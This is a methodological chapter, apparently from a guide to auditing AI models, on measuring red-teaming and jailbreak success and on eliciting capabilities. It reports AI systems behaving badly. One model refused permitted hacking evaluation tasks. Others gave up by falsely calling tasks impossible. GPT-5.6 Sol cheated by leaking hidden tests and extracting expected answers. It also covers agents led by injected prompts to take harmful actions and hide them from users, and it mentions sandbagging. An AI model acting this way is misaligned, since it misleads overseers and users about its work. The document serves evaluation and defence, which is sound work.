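A crowd tries many kinds of attacks, but a few people may find most of the ones that work. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a later Gray Swan competition with 464 participants. They think a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. An auditor who hires ten testers could therefore get a very different result depending on whether any of them is that skilled.

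NIST advises choosing testers for their ability to succeed at the task, their knowledge of the subject and their independence from the developer. One person rarely has every skill. A virologist can tell whether an answer would work in a laboratory but may be poor at getting past a model's refusals, so it makes sense to pair them with someone skilled at that.

Pay affects what testers look for. The 2025 competition awarded prizes for the number of successes, for speed and for being the first to break a model. A prize for the number of successes encourages people to repeat an easy attack, while a prize for breaking a model first encourages them to work on the hardest target.

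An automated attacker is usually another language model that writes an attack, reads the reply and tries again. It can make thousands of attempts overnight, and the auditor can repeat the same campaign after every fix. But it may keep producing variations on well-known methods. If the budget allows, the auditor should use both human experts and an automated attacker, with the experts looking for new approaches and the attacker trying many versions of each.

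### Grading outputs and counting attempts

Dziemian and colleagues describe a competition that covered 13 models and 41 scenarios. An attacker had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final reply to the user. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the action, and a language model graded the reply from 0 to 10 against up to three criteria. The program's check is fairly reliable because it only has to match an action to a pattern, but judging whether a reply hides something is harder.

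In the 2025 competition, automated judges made the first decision and participants could appeal to human experts. Appeals correct only attempts that were wrongly rejected, since nobody has a reason to appeal a success that the judge granted by mistake. An auditor should therefore have people check the successes as well.

Chouldechova and colleagues show how a judge's mistakes change the result. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the measured rate is

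TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In one example, attacks on two systems both actually succeed 50% of the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the outputs from each. Yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge counts more failed attacks as successes on the second system.

False alarms distort the measured success rate most when real successes are rare. Suppose that 0.5% of attacks succeed, and that the judge recognises 90% of the successes but wrongly counts 1% of the failures as successes. The measured rate will be about 1.4%, and more than two thirds of the recorded successes will be false.

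The auditor also needs a record of every attempt, including the ones that testers abandoned. After removing duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 attempts. Participants submitted 67,634 of these for judging, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate is therefore 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions. Dziemian and colleagues use the rate per attempt, which is the better choice because a real attacker also spends time on failures.

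Such differences can mislead someone who compares two studies. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives an average success rate of 12.7% per user session, but only about 3.4% of attempts succeeded. A reader who compared that 12.7% with the later competition's 3.2% might conclude that agents had become four times safer in a year.

For each attempt, the log should contain the model version and settings, the safeguards in use, the whole conversation, the time and the judge's decision. Testers should then rerun each successful attack several times. Many of the attacks that Dziemian and colleagues reran failed the second time, even against the model they had broken before.

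### Attack success rates and budgets

An attack success rate is meaningful only if the number of attempts is stated, because an attacker can raise the rate by trying more often. As with repeated attempts at a benchmark question, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts works is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the chance per attempt.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 392 attempts |
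| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 32% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 98% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a published comparison that reported success on 89% of requests for its own new attack and 31% for an established one. The new attack got 392 responses per request, with only the most promising one judged, while the established attack got a single response, so the figures do not show which attack is better.

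Chouldechova and colleagues also tested Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, without any attack technique. They sent it 160 plain requests, 50 times each at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one response was judged a success. In an earlier study, the best of 17 attack methods had scored 88% on the same model with about 50 attempts, though with a different judge. Much of the attacks' apparent effectiveness may have come from repetition. Llama 2 is an old model, but any new attack should still have to beat plain requests repeated for the same number of attempts.

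"Success rate" can also mean either the share of attempts that work or the share of goals the attacker eventually reaches. In the later Gray Swan competition, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate per attempt, 0.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, 8.5%. But over about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, participants succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%), and they succeeded in all 37 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The second measure is more relevant to a company worried about a single disastrous leak.

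The number of successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, and attackers showed little sign of running out of ideas. They would therefore probably have broken Opus 4.5 in more scenarios if the competition had lasted longer.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. Real attackers usually know less. But a better team with more time could exceed these rates, so they are not a true upper bound. Most of the models also ran with their reasoning switched off, which may have made the attacks more likely to succeed. Employees of several companies whose models were tested co-wrote the paper, although participants did not know which model they were attacking.

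In the competition, attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44–81% of the time. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. An auditor with a library of old attacks should therefore begin with those that broke the strongest models. If attacks collected from weak models fail, that is little evidence that the model being tested is safe.

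### Measuring the attacker's time and money

Auditors can also measure how much effort it takes to find an attack that works reliably. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) look for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that get past a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says they found one in every system they tested. But the expert effort needed to find one for biological misuse rose by a factor of 40 between two models released six months apart.

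Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, gives the times behind that figure. His team at AISI needed about 10 minutes for the first model and more than seven hours for the second. He calls time "a pretty rough metric". For example, the team used a public attack it already knew, so the 10 minutes doesn't include the time somebody else spent inventing it. Testers also improve with practice, which makes it harder to compare times from different years.

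How hard a model is to break depends heavily on the category of request. Davies reports that one model took about five hours to break for a narrow set of biological requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful ones. He attributes the difference to the developer's investment in the biological safeguards. In data from a Gray Swan competition, a benchmark of general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). An auditor should therefore name the category in every finding and should not assume a more capable model will be harder to break.

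The research organisation FAR.AI measures an attacker's effort in money. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), it tested four leading models under identical conditions to find what an attacker would have to pay to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It got this help from Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not get it from Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

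A price is easy to compare with an attacker's budget, and almost any criminal can afford $300. But the auditor has to state what the price includes. The expert who designed the attack may cost far more than the computing time, and the next attacker can copy the design for free. FAR.AI also published a minimum standard consisting only of defences that developers already use in their products, so developers of the weaker models can hardly argue that better safeguards are impractical.

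The time and money a jailbreak takes do not measure the harm it could do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has released a first framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks that bypass cybersecurity safeguards, according to Business Standard's *Explained*.

### Repairing the model and testing it again

Adversarial testing often leads directly to fixes. In joint biosecurity testing, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), OpenAI and Anthropic found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new ways to create universal jailbreaks. AISI's testers report such attacks to the developers and work with them on fixes.

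NIST suggests repeating the red teaming after a developer adds safeguards. The retest should have four parts:

1. The testers rerun the original attack many times, since a single failure may be luck.
2. They try variations that the developer has not seen.
3. People who did not take part in the first test look for new attacks with the same budget as before.
4. They send harmless requests on the same subject to check that the repair does not block them.

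The second and third parts matter because a developer can easily block one attack without fixing the underlying weakness. Dziemian and colleagues note that attackers who adapt have beaten defences against which fixed attacks had a reported success rate of 0%. The auditor should therefore withhold some variations until the retest is over, then disclose all of them.

### When no attack succeeds

Suppose the bank's testers make 500 attempts and none succeeds. The 95% upper bound on the true success rate is the rate p at which 500 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

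(1 − p)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.006, or 0.6%.

If every attempt fails, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives an approximate 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate. For 500 failed attempts, the bound is 0.6%, or about 6,000 successes in a million similar uses, so the test cannot rule out thousands of incidents at a busy bank. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million attempts without a success.

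The 0.6% bound may be too low. Testers often try many versions of a few ideas, and these are no more independent than benchmark questions about the same passage. If the 500 attempts were 25 versions of each of 20 ideas, and all the versions of an idea succeed or fail together, the testers effectively made 20 attempts and the bound is about 14%. Even with 500 independent attempts, the bound rises to about 0.75% if the judge misses 20% of real successes.

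The larger problem is that the bound applies only to future attempts of the same kind as the tests. It works for customers who trigger a failure by accident, provided the testers sampled what customers do, but not for an attacker who searches for failures, because the attacker learns from each refusal and repeats whatever works.

Suppose one wording in 10,000 always works. Testers who try 500 wordings at random have a 95% chance of missing it. In a million ordinary uses, it would come up about 100 times, which is well within the bound. But an attacker whose program tries 30,000 wordings has a 95% chance of finding it. The attacker can then succeed every time, and so can everyone else if the attacker publishes the wording.

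Dziemian and colleagues found reusable attacks like this. A group of 63 nearly identical attacks from one participant worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

### Forecasting rare behaviours from smaller samples

A developer may test a few thousand queries before release and then receive billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) offer a way to forecast how a model will behave at that scale without running millions of tests, by measuring how close each failed query came to succeeding.

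Every query has an elicitation probability, which is the chance that a single answer to it will show the forbidden behaviour. Two queries may both produce refusals in a test, although one would succeed once in 1,000 tries and the other practically never. Their method has five steps:

1. Draw a sample of queries from the same source as the queries the model will receive after release.
2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability p, either from the log-probabilities of a chosen forbidden answer or by sampling many answers.
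3. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest.
4. Fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
5. Extend the line to rarer queries. For a deployment of 100,000 queries, read off the score that only one query in 100,000 would exceed, and convert it back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. In this theory, the upper tails of many distributions approach one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel, for which the relationship in step 4 is approximately linear.

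Suppose, in a simplified example with two data points instead of the real method's ten, that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻³. A tenfold increase in queries has shrunk the exponent by a quarter, from 4 to 3. In a straight-line extrapolation, each further tenfold increase shrinks it by another quarter, to 2.25 and then to about 1.69. The worst of 10,000 queries should therefore succeed about 0.6% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 2%. An attacker who found the 2% query and sent it 50 times would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

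Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a Claude model without refusal training write 100,000 queries for each substance, then used small samples of queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability in much larger samples. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all sample sizes and models.

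Some forecasts were very wrong. The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were off by less than one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders on average. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, which is the worse kind of error for a safety decision. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores underestimated it 72% of the time.

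Most of these tests measured the probability of the model producing one specific sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses other ways of giving the same help. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. The forecasts were correct in 75% of cases about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

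A later paper, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), forecasts the chance that at least one of n future queries will have a risk above a chosen threshold. If F is the share of queries at or below the threshold, that chance is 1 − Fⁿ. For example, if one query in 10,000 is above the threshold, the chance is about 63% over 10,000 queries. The paper's test used 309 queries with 25 paraphrases each, 30% of them to make the forecast and 70% to stand in for deployment. The forecast therefore extrapolated to little more than twice as many queries, which is much easier than the hundredfold extrapolation in the earlier work.

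These forecasts still assume that future queries will come from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues studied attackers who do not adapt, and acknowledge that real ones may. If the sample contains no attacks of a certain kind, the line gives no information about how well that kind works. Because the line is fitted to only ten points, it can also change a lot depending on which queries are sampled. The method cannot replace a team that searches for new attacks, but an auditor can reasonably use it to forecast accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and should refit it to real queries after release.

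### What a success or a failure proves

One verified success proves that a weakness exists in the version the testers attacked. This proof needs no confidence interval or assumption about how typical the attack was. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this use of red teaming to an existence proof, and do not apply their criticism of success rates to it. The auditor only has to confirm that the output is the forbidden result and that the log records how the tester got it.

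If testers find no weakness, an auditor can claim only that the attacks they tried failed under the conditions tested, as in "Six specialists made 4,000 attempts in three weeks, with every safeguard on, and did not get the assistant to misdirect a payment." Likewise, FAR.AI's result for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol shows only that both models withstood the attacks FAR.AI tried. By late 2025, AISI's testers had found a universal jailbreak in every system they had tested, so an auditor whose team finds none has good reason to suspect that a longer search would find one.

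## Eliciting capabilities with tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning

At tier 2, testers attack a product to see whether it will do something forbidden. At tier 3, auditors help the model succeed in order to estimate what a capable user could get from it with good tools, a reasonable budget and some patience.

In its example guidelines for eliciting capabilities, METR (2024) asks evaluators to measure what someone could plausibly get from a model by improving it after training, because a thief or an employee might fine-tune it. Even if nobody can fine-tune it, a popular model has many users, and some will find better prompts and tools than the auditor did. METR also worries that a developer could adjust a model to fail a test's particular tasks while keeping most of the underlying ability. This is less likely to succeed if the testers actively try to improve the model's performance.

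The elicitation gap can be large. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as training with five to twenty times the compute. METR's template for companies behind the frontier calls for a new evaluation after every fourfold increase in effective compute, so poor elicitation could underestimate a model by one or two of those steps. An auditor can't measure the whole gap, because nobody knows what the best possible method would achieve. Finding a better method only shows that the gap was at least as large as the improvement.

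### The methods in order of cost

| Method | Example | What the auditor needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better prompts | Ask the model to plan, or to split the task into parts | Black-box access |
| Tools | Command line, Python interpreter, web search | Black-box access |
| Agent loop | The model acts, reads the result and acts again | Black-box access |
| More tokens and attempts | 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million | Black-box access and money |
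| Task-specific scaffold | Several copies of the model that criticise each other's attack plans | Black-box access and engineers |
| Helpful-only version | The same model without refusal training | The developer's cooperation |
| Fine-tuning | Further training on good worked solutions | Fine-tuning access |
| Work on internals | Altering the model's activations while it answers | White-box access |

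The order is rough. A large token budget can cost more than a short fine-tuning run, and a helpful-only version costs the auditor almost nothing if the developer agrees to supply it. An auditor who can get that version should start with it, to avoid spending days on prompts that only get around refusals.

Most tier 3 tests are based on the agent loop. AISI uses the common ReAct design, which works much like ARC's scaffold for GPT-4. The loop repeats until the model submits the right answer or reaches a limit. If the model writes a message without calling a tool, the scaffold prompts it to continue.

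METR says a scaffold should, at a minimum, let the model reason in writing, use a command line and see the output, and manage tasks that don't fit in its context window. A common way to manage long tasks is compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the conversation with a summary that the model writes.

### One model under two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

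The Standard harness is the same minimal interface for every company's models, and the model decides which notes to carry forward from turn to turn. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
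| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. At maximum effort the gap is about 36 points, and at low effort it is about 80. The lower scores occurred because the model lost its earlier reasoning between turns. A tight budget doesn't explain them, since the Provider Adapter runs were also cheaper at every setting.

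ARC Prize now reports both results. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models. The Provider Adapter score is the relevant one for an audit of what a user could achieve, because users can switch those features on. OpenAI had made a similar point in July about its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra show that the harness can greatly affect scores.

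An auditor should therefore ask the developer which settings it recommends before building anything. An outsider could easily have used a plain harness at low effort, recorded 17.5%, and concluded that Astra was bad at these games.

### Choosing a token budget

Most agent tests stop the model after a fixed number of tokens. AISI and Irregular, which also tests models' hacking skills, argued in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved around 8% of its self-contained hacking tasks only once they had at least 10 million tokens. Some tasks took up to 50 million.

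A token budget that is ample for short tasks can make a model look incapable of long ones, because long tasks need more tokens. On AISI's hacking tasks and METR's software tasks, the fewest tokens any model needed was roughly proportional to the time a skilled person would take, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1. A 20-hour task would therefore need about 8 to 20 times as many tokens as a one-hour task.

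The token budget also has a large effect on time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. AISI estimates that the best current models have an 80% horizon on hacking tasks of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The increase is clear, but the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation because the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours.

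Extra tokens raise scores on only some benchmarks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, with 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt, ten to a thousand times the usual budgets. Scores kept rising well past the usual budget on programming tasks in a terminal, research-level mathematics and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model levelled off within the usual budget. AISI's explanation is that more compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

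An auditor should test the model at several token budgets and plot its score against the tokens used. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, it is a lower bound on the model's capability. If the score has levelled off, the auditor should check that a time limit or a cap on the number of turns didn't cause this. AISI is working to define "minimum informative budgets", the points at which more compute no longer lets a model solve harder tasks.

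### Repeated attempts and the need for a checker

Suppose a model breaks into a test server on 10% of its attempts. Over ten independent attempts, its chance of at least one success rises to about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰), much as repeated attacks on a chatbot are more likely to succeed than a single one. An attacker would care about the 65%, because they can easily tell whether a break-in worked and nine failures may cost only a few dollars.

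The calculation depends on a reliable checker. A person who asks ten times for a repair to a failed experiment gets ten answers and may not know which is right. Choosing one at random leaves the chance of success at 10%. Suppose a mediocre checker accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and the user acts on the first answer it accepts. On each attempt, it has a 9% chance of accepting a right answer and the same chance of accepting a wrong one. Over ten attempts, the user ends up with a right answer about 43% of the time and a wrong one equally often.

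The attempts must also be independent. If the 10% is an average over ten kinds of server, and the model always gets into one kind and never into the others, ten attempts at each server will still get it into only 10% of them. An auditor can tell whether this is happening by reporting results task by task.

McFadyen and colleagues tested how much a checker helps. Models could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt. In one condition they learned whether each answer was correct, and in the other only that it had been saved. Repeated submission improved scores on every benchmark, and feedback made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam and a set of software repairs. The auditor should give the model only the feedback that a real user would have. That means full feedback for most hacking tasks, but little or none for advice about a laboratory procedure that takes weeks to try.

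Several short attempts cannot always replace one long one. Splitting the same budget across separate attempts worked best on question-and-answer tests and worst on tasks where the model builds on its earlier work in one environment. For example, a model that needs 30 million tokens to get through a network will not do it in ten separate attempts of 3 million tokens each.

### Tuning on some tasks and testing on others

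An auditor who tunes a scaffold on the same tasks that produce the final score will overestimate the model's capabilities, just as one who tunes prompts on a benchmark's test questions would. AISI's protocol therefore keeps test material out of the tuning. The team starts by setting a baseline to measure improvements against, deciding how it will analyse the results and running a small pilot study. It also records failed ideas so that colleagues don't repeat them.

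METR's guidelines go further into what to do with each failure. Evaluators work on a set of development tasks, find out why the model failed, and sort the failures into three kinds:

- **Spurious failures** have an easy fix that would work on nearly any task. The model refuses, or a bug cuts off the end of its instructions.
- **Real failures** have no obvious fix. The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea, for example.
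- **Tradeoffs** have a fix that helps on one task but may hurt on others. An agent might check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, but telling it to hurry could make it careless elsewhere.

Evaluators try to reduce all three on the development tasks. Once they move to the test tasks, they may still fix spurious failures and any tradeoffs they decided beforehand to treat as spurious, but not real failures. METR suggests identifying spurious failures by asking whether an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct them. Spurious failures also tend to recur in the same direction, as when a model always assumes a task is easier than it is.

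Suppose an auditor has 40 hacking tasks and sets aside 15 for development. On the other 25, the model succeeds at 10, or 40%. The 15 failures include three refusals and one crashed server. The auditor fixes the causes and reruns those four tasks, and the model succeeds at three, which raises the score to 52%. METR also allows evaluators to count spurious failures like these as successes without a rerun, which is quicker but would give a more generous score of 56%.

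The auditor should not rerun the other 11 failures. If the model had a 40% chance of succeeding at each on a second try, rerunning them would add about four successes by luck and raise the score to about 70%. That might be a fair estimate of what the model can do in two attempts, but the auditor would be reporting it as a single-attempt score.

METR also lists warning signs that something has gone wrong:

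- The model does much better on the development tasks than on the test tasks, so the scaffold may suit only the tasks that the auditor tuned it on.
- The model fails many easy tasks, which suggests poor elicitation.
- Scores on a single task vary wildly, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10. The task may be ambiguous, or the agent may sometimes crash.
- The total score falls after evaluators exclude or rerun some attempts. METR treats this as evidence of gaming, because fixing spurious failures should only raise a score.

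METR lets evaluators stop tuning once they have fixed every spurious failure on the development tasks and dealt with all other major kinds of failure. They can also stop if they have dealt with the five most important causes of failure and new ones keep appearing. Five is arbitrary, but a fixed rule is useful because an auditor with a deadline can always find a reason to stop. It would be sensible to also require more tuning if the last few changes were still producing large gains.

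At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. METR would ideally have another team test this claim by trying to beat their score. That is probably the best use of any leftover money, since people who have spent three weeks on a scaffold will find it hard to see what they missed. METR described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet run a full evaluation with them.

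### Reading transcripts for avoidable failures

An auditor has to read what the model did to sort its failures. AISI usually reports the share of tasks that an agent solves, but *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* warns that this figure can hide important details. In a case study, AISI examined 6,390 transcripts from nine models that each attempted 71 hacking tasks ten times. The models were released between February 2024 and May 2025 and are well behind today's, but auditors should still look for the same kinds of fault.

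One model did not engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. In these, it sent messages such as "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that" hundreds of times per attempt, usually through the tool for submitting answers, which it called about 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The scoring program recorded these refusals as ordinary failures. AISI concluded that it couldn't tell whether the model could solve the tasks it refused.

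Other models worked for a while, then gave up by declaring the task impossible, asking the user for help or writing instructions for somebody else to follow. In a sample of unsolved tasks, three models did this in 20–60% of their messages. These models also called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, and AISI thought different instructions might have raised the rate of tool calls. AISI set every reasoning model to a high reasoning effort, but one developer's models still did very little reasoning.

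Thousands of long transcripts are too many to read in full, so AISI combined several methods. Researchers first read a sample of failures. They then compared simple measurements across all the attempts, such as the number of messages and how often each tool was used, and had a language model label some of the messages. The message counts exposed the worst problem, a suspicious cluster of the refusing model's transcripts at about 800 messages. An auditor can chart message counts in an hour and should do so before reporting any score.

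### AISI's simulated network attack

AISI's longest hacking tests show how much a capability result can depend on the budget and on chance. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that the full attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish AISI's multi-step cyber test, in 3 of 10 runs with up to 100 million tokens each. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. No model in AISI's tests finished with fewer than 30 million tokens, so under a 10-million-token cap every model would have appeared unable to finish.

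AISI later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it finished in 6 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier checkpoint. The success rate seems to have doubled, but ten runs of each are too few to be sure. The exact binomial 95% interval, which is valid for small samples, is about 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10 and about 26% to 88% for 6 in 10. If the two checkpoints were equally good and nine of the 20 runs succeeded, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 37% of the time.

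Better evidence that the newer checkpoint was stronger is that it also finished AISI's other simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 runs. No model had finished that network before. The number of completed steps is also more informative than a pass or fail, because it distinguishes a run that stopped at step 31 from one that stopped at step 3.

The number of runs an auditor needs depends on the claim. As with jailbreaks, one verified success is enough to show that the model can do the task. To estimate a success rate of around 45% to within 10 percentage points, the auditor would need about 95 runs.

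The results may overstate the model's ability to carry out real attacks, because AISI's network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. They may also understate it, because AISI expects that scores would have kept rising beyond 100 million tokens.

Cooling Tower also shows why auditors should find out where a model got stuck. It tests attacks on the equipment that controls industrial machinery. The earlier checkpoint failed, but it got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary office computers, so its failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

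### Recovering an ability that researchers have hidden

Auditors rarely know everything a model can do, so they can't easily tell whether an elicitation method works. To test a method, researchers hide an ability they know a model has and then try to recover it.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), researchers trained models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password. Without the password, it was very hard to find a prompt that brought out these abilities. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations often restored them, even when the demonstrations covered only a narrow part of the subject. This is encouraging for auditors who can't safely write demonstrations of the dangerous task itself. When the researchers had no demonstrations but could judge the answers, reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good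 answers, often worked too but was somewhat less reliable.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, studied another way capabilities can be hidden. They applied eight methods of unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge of one subject and leave the rest intact, to Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. The target was knowledge of biology that could help someone cause harm. Before unlearning, the model answered 70% of a set of multiple-choice questions correctly. Afterwards, the best version from each method scored between 24% and 32%, close to guessing.

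Che and colleagues then tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that changed only the prompt and six that changed the model's weights or activations. No prompt attack raised any version's score above 39%. The best attack on weights or activations raised the score to between 57% and 71% for seven of the eight methods. For the eighth, the score reached only 36%, but that method had damaged the model so badly that the model often struggled to write fluently.

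Fine-tuning was especially effective. Che and colleagues used at most 128 examples and 16 training steps, and for six of the eight methods a single step raised the score by more than 25 points. They also compared attacks across 65 versions of the model, including weaker ones from earlier in the unlearning. The better of two kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of them. It also matched or beat a separate set of attacks, which AISI had kept secret from most of the team, on 60.

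If a model still fails after competent fine-tuning, an auditor could reasonably conclude that it is unlikely to succeed with a clever prompt. But the experiment covers only one small model, and a larger one may behave differently.

Changing the activations was less effective at restoring the knowledge, but it helped predict which versions would be vulnerable to prompt attacks. It also needed less computing than the leading automated prompt attacks, so auditors with white-box access can use it as a quick check of whether an ability is still there.

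Fine-tuning can also teach a model a new ability, which would make a test for hidden abilities misleading. This is possible in principle for the versions that Che and colleagues trained on biology papers, but 16 training steps are very few for learning a subject. To check, an auditor can give the same training to a model that never had the knowledge. If that model improves just as much, the training probably taught the ability.

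*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) notes that capabilities may be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from models that underperform because of their own goals or reasoning. Success on password-locked models is therefore a minimum standard for an elicitation method.

### How cheating changes the result

Under strong elicitation, a model with good tools and a large budget may find a way to score well without doing the task. This problem hardly arises with a quiz.

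METR (2026) encountered this problem in June when testing GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks. OpenAI had given METR extensive access, including the model's raw reasoning, a "railfree" version and a setup guide for OpenAI's own coding harness. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task disallowed. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness.

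METR's estimate of the 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on how it scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Copying the answer doesn't show whether a model could have solved the task itself, so the 11.3 hours may be too low and the 270 too high. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR without data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

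If a model cheats by exploiting a flaw in a task, it is better to fix the flaw, state the rule more clearly and run the task again. METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how much a model cheats, so clearer instructions may help. In a hacking test, the auditor should also consider whether the shortcut demonstrates the skill being tested. A model that breaks into the scoring program has failed the assigned task but has still shown some hacking ability.

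METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but it rests less on METR's own test than a reader might assume. OpenAI also had to approve the published report, although METR says this did not lead it to change its conclusions or tone.

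### How much elicitation is realistic

Critics could say that tier 3 measures what a team of experts can do with a model, and that hardly any real user has such a team. METR acknowledges in its guide to its autonomy evaluations that its protocol may overestimate a model's capabilities if evaluators wrongly treat some failures as spurious. Hints from testers can also lead to overestimates. When OpenAI's testers gave o3 part of the code for an intrusion, the result reflected their help as well as the model's capabilities.

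AISI's answer is to match the elicitation to the attacker. Its protocol considers how well different attackers could improve a model, how much they know about the subject, and how much computing they can afford. An auditor could report three results for the same model:

1. what a beginner gets from the ordinary chatbot;
2. what a competent programmer gets with a public scaffold and $1,000;
3. what a well-funded team gets if it steals the weights and can fine-tune them.

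The third result would be misleading about what ordinary customers could do with the model, but it is the right one for deciding how well to guard the weights. If the auditor has time for only one test, the strongest is usually the best choice, because a model that fails it will probably fail the others. If the model succeeds, the auditor would need the weaker tests to find out who else could get the same result.

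What counts as realistic also changes over time. Token prices tend to fall, and a scaffold that took experts a month to build may be free to download a year later. If an audit's conclusion has to hold until the next audit, the auditor should allow for somewhat better methods than users have today.

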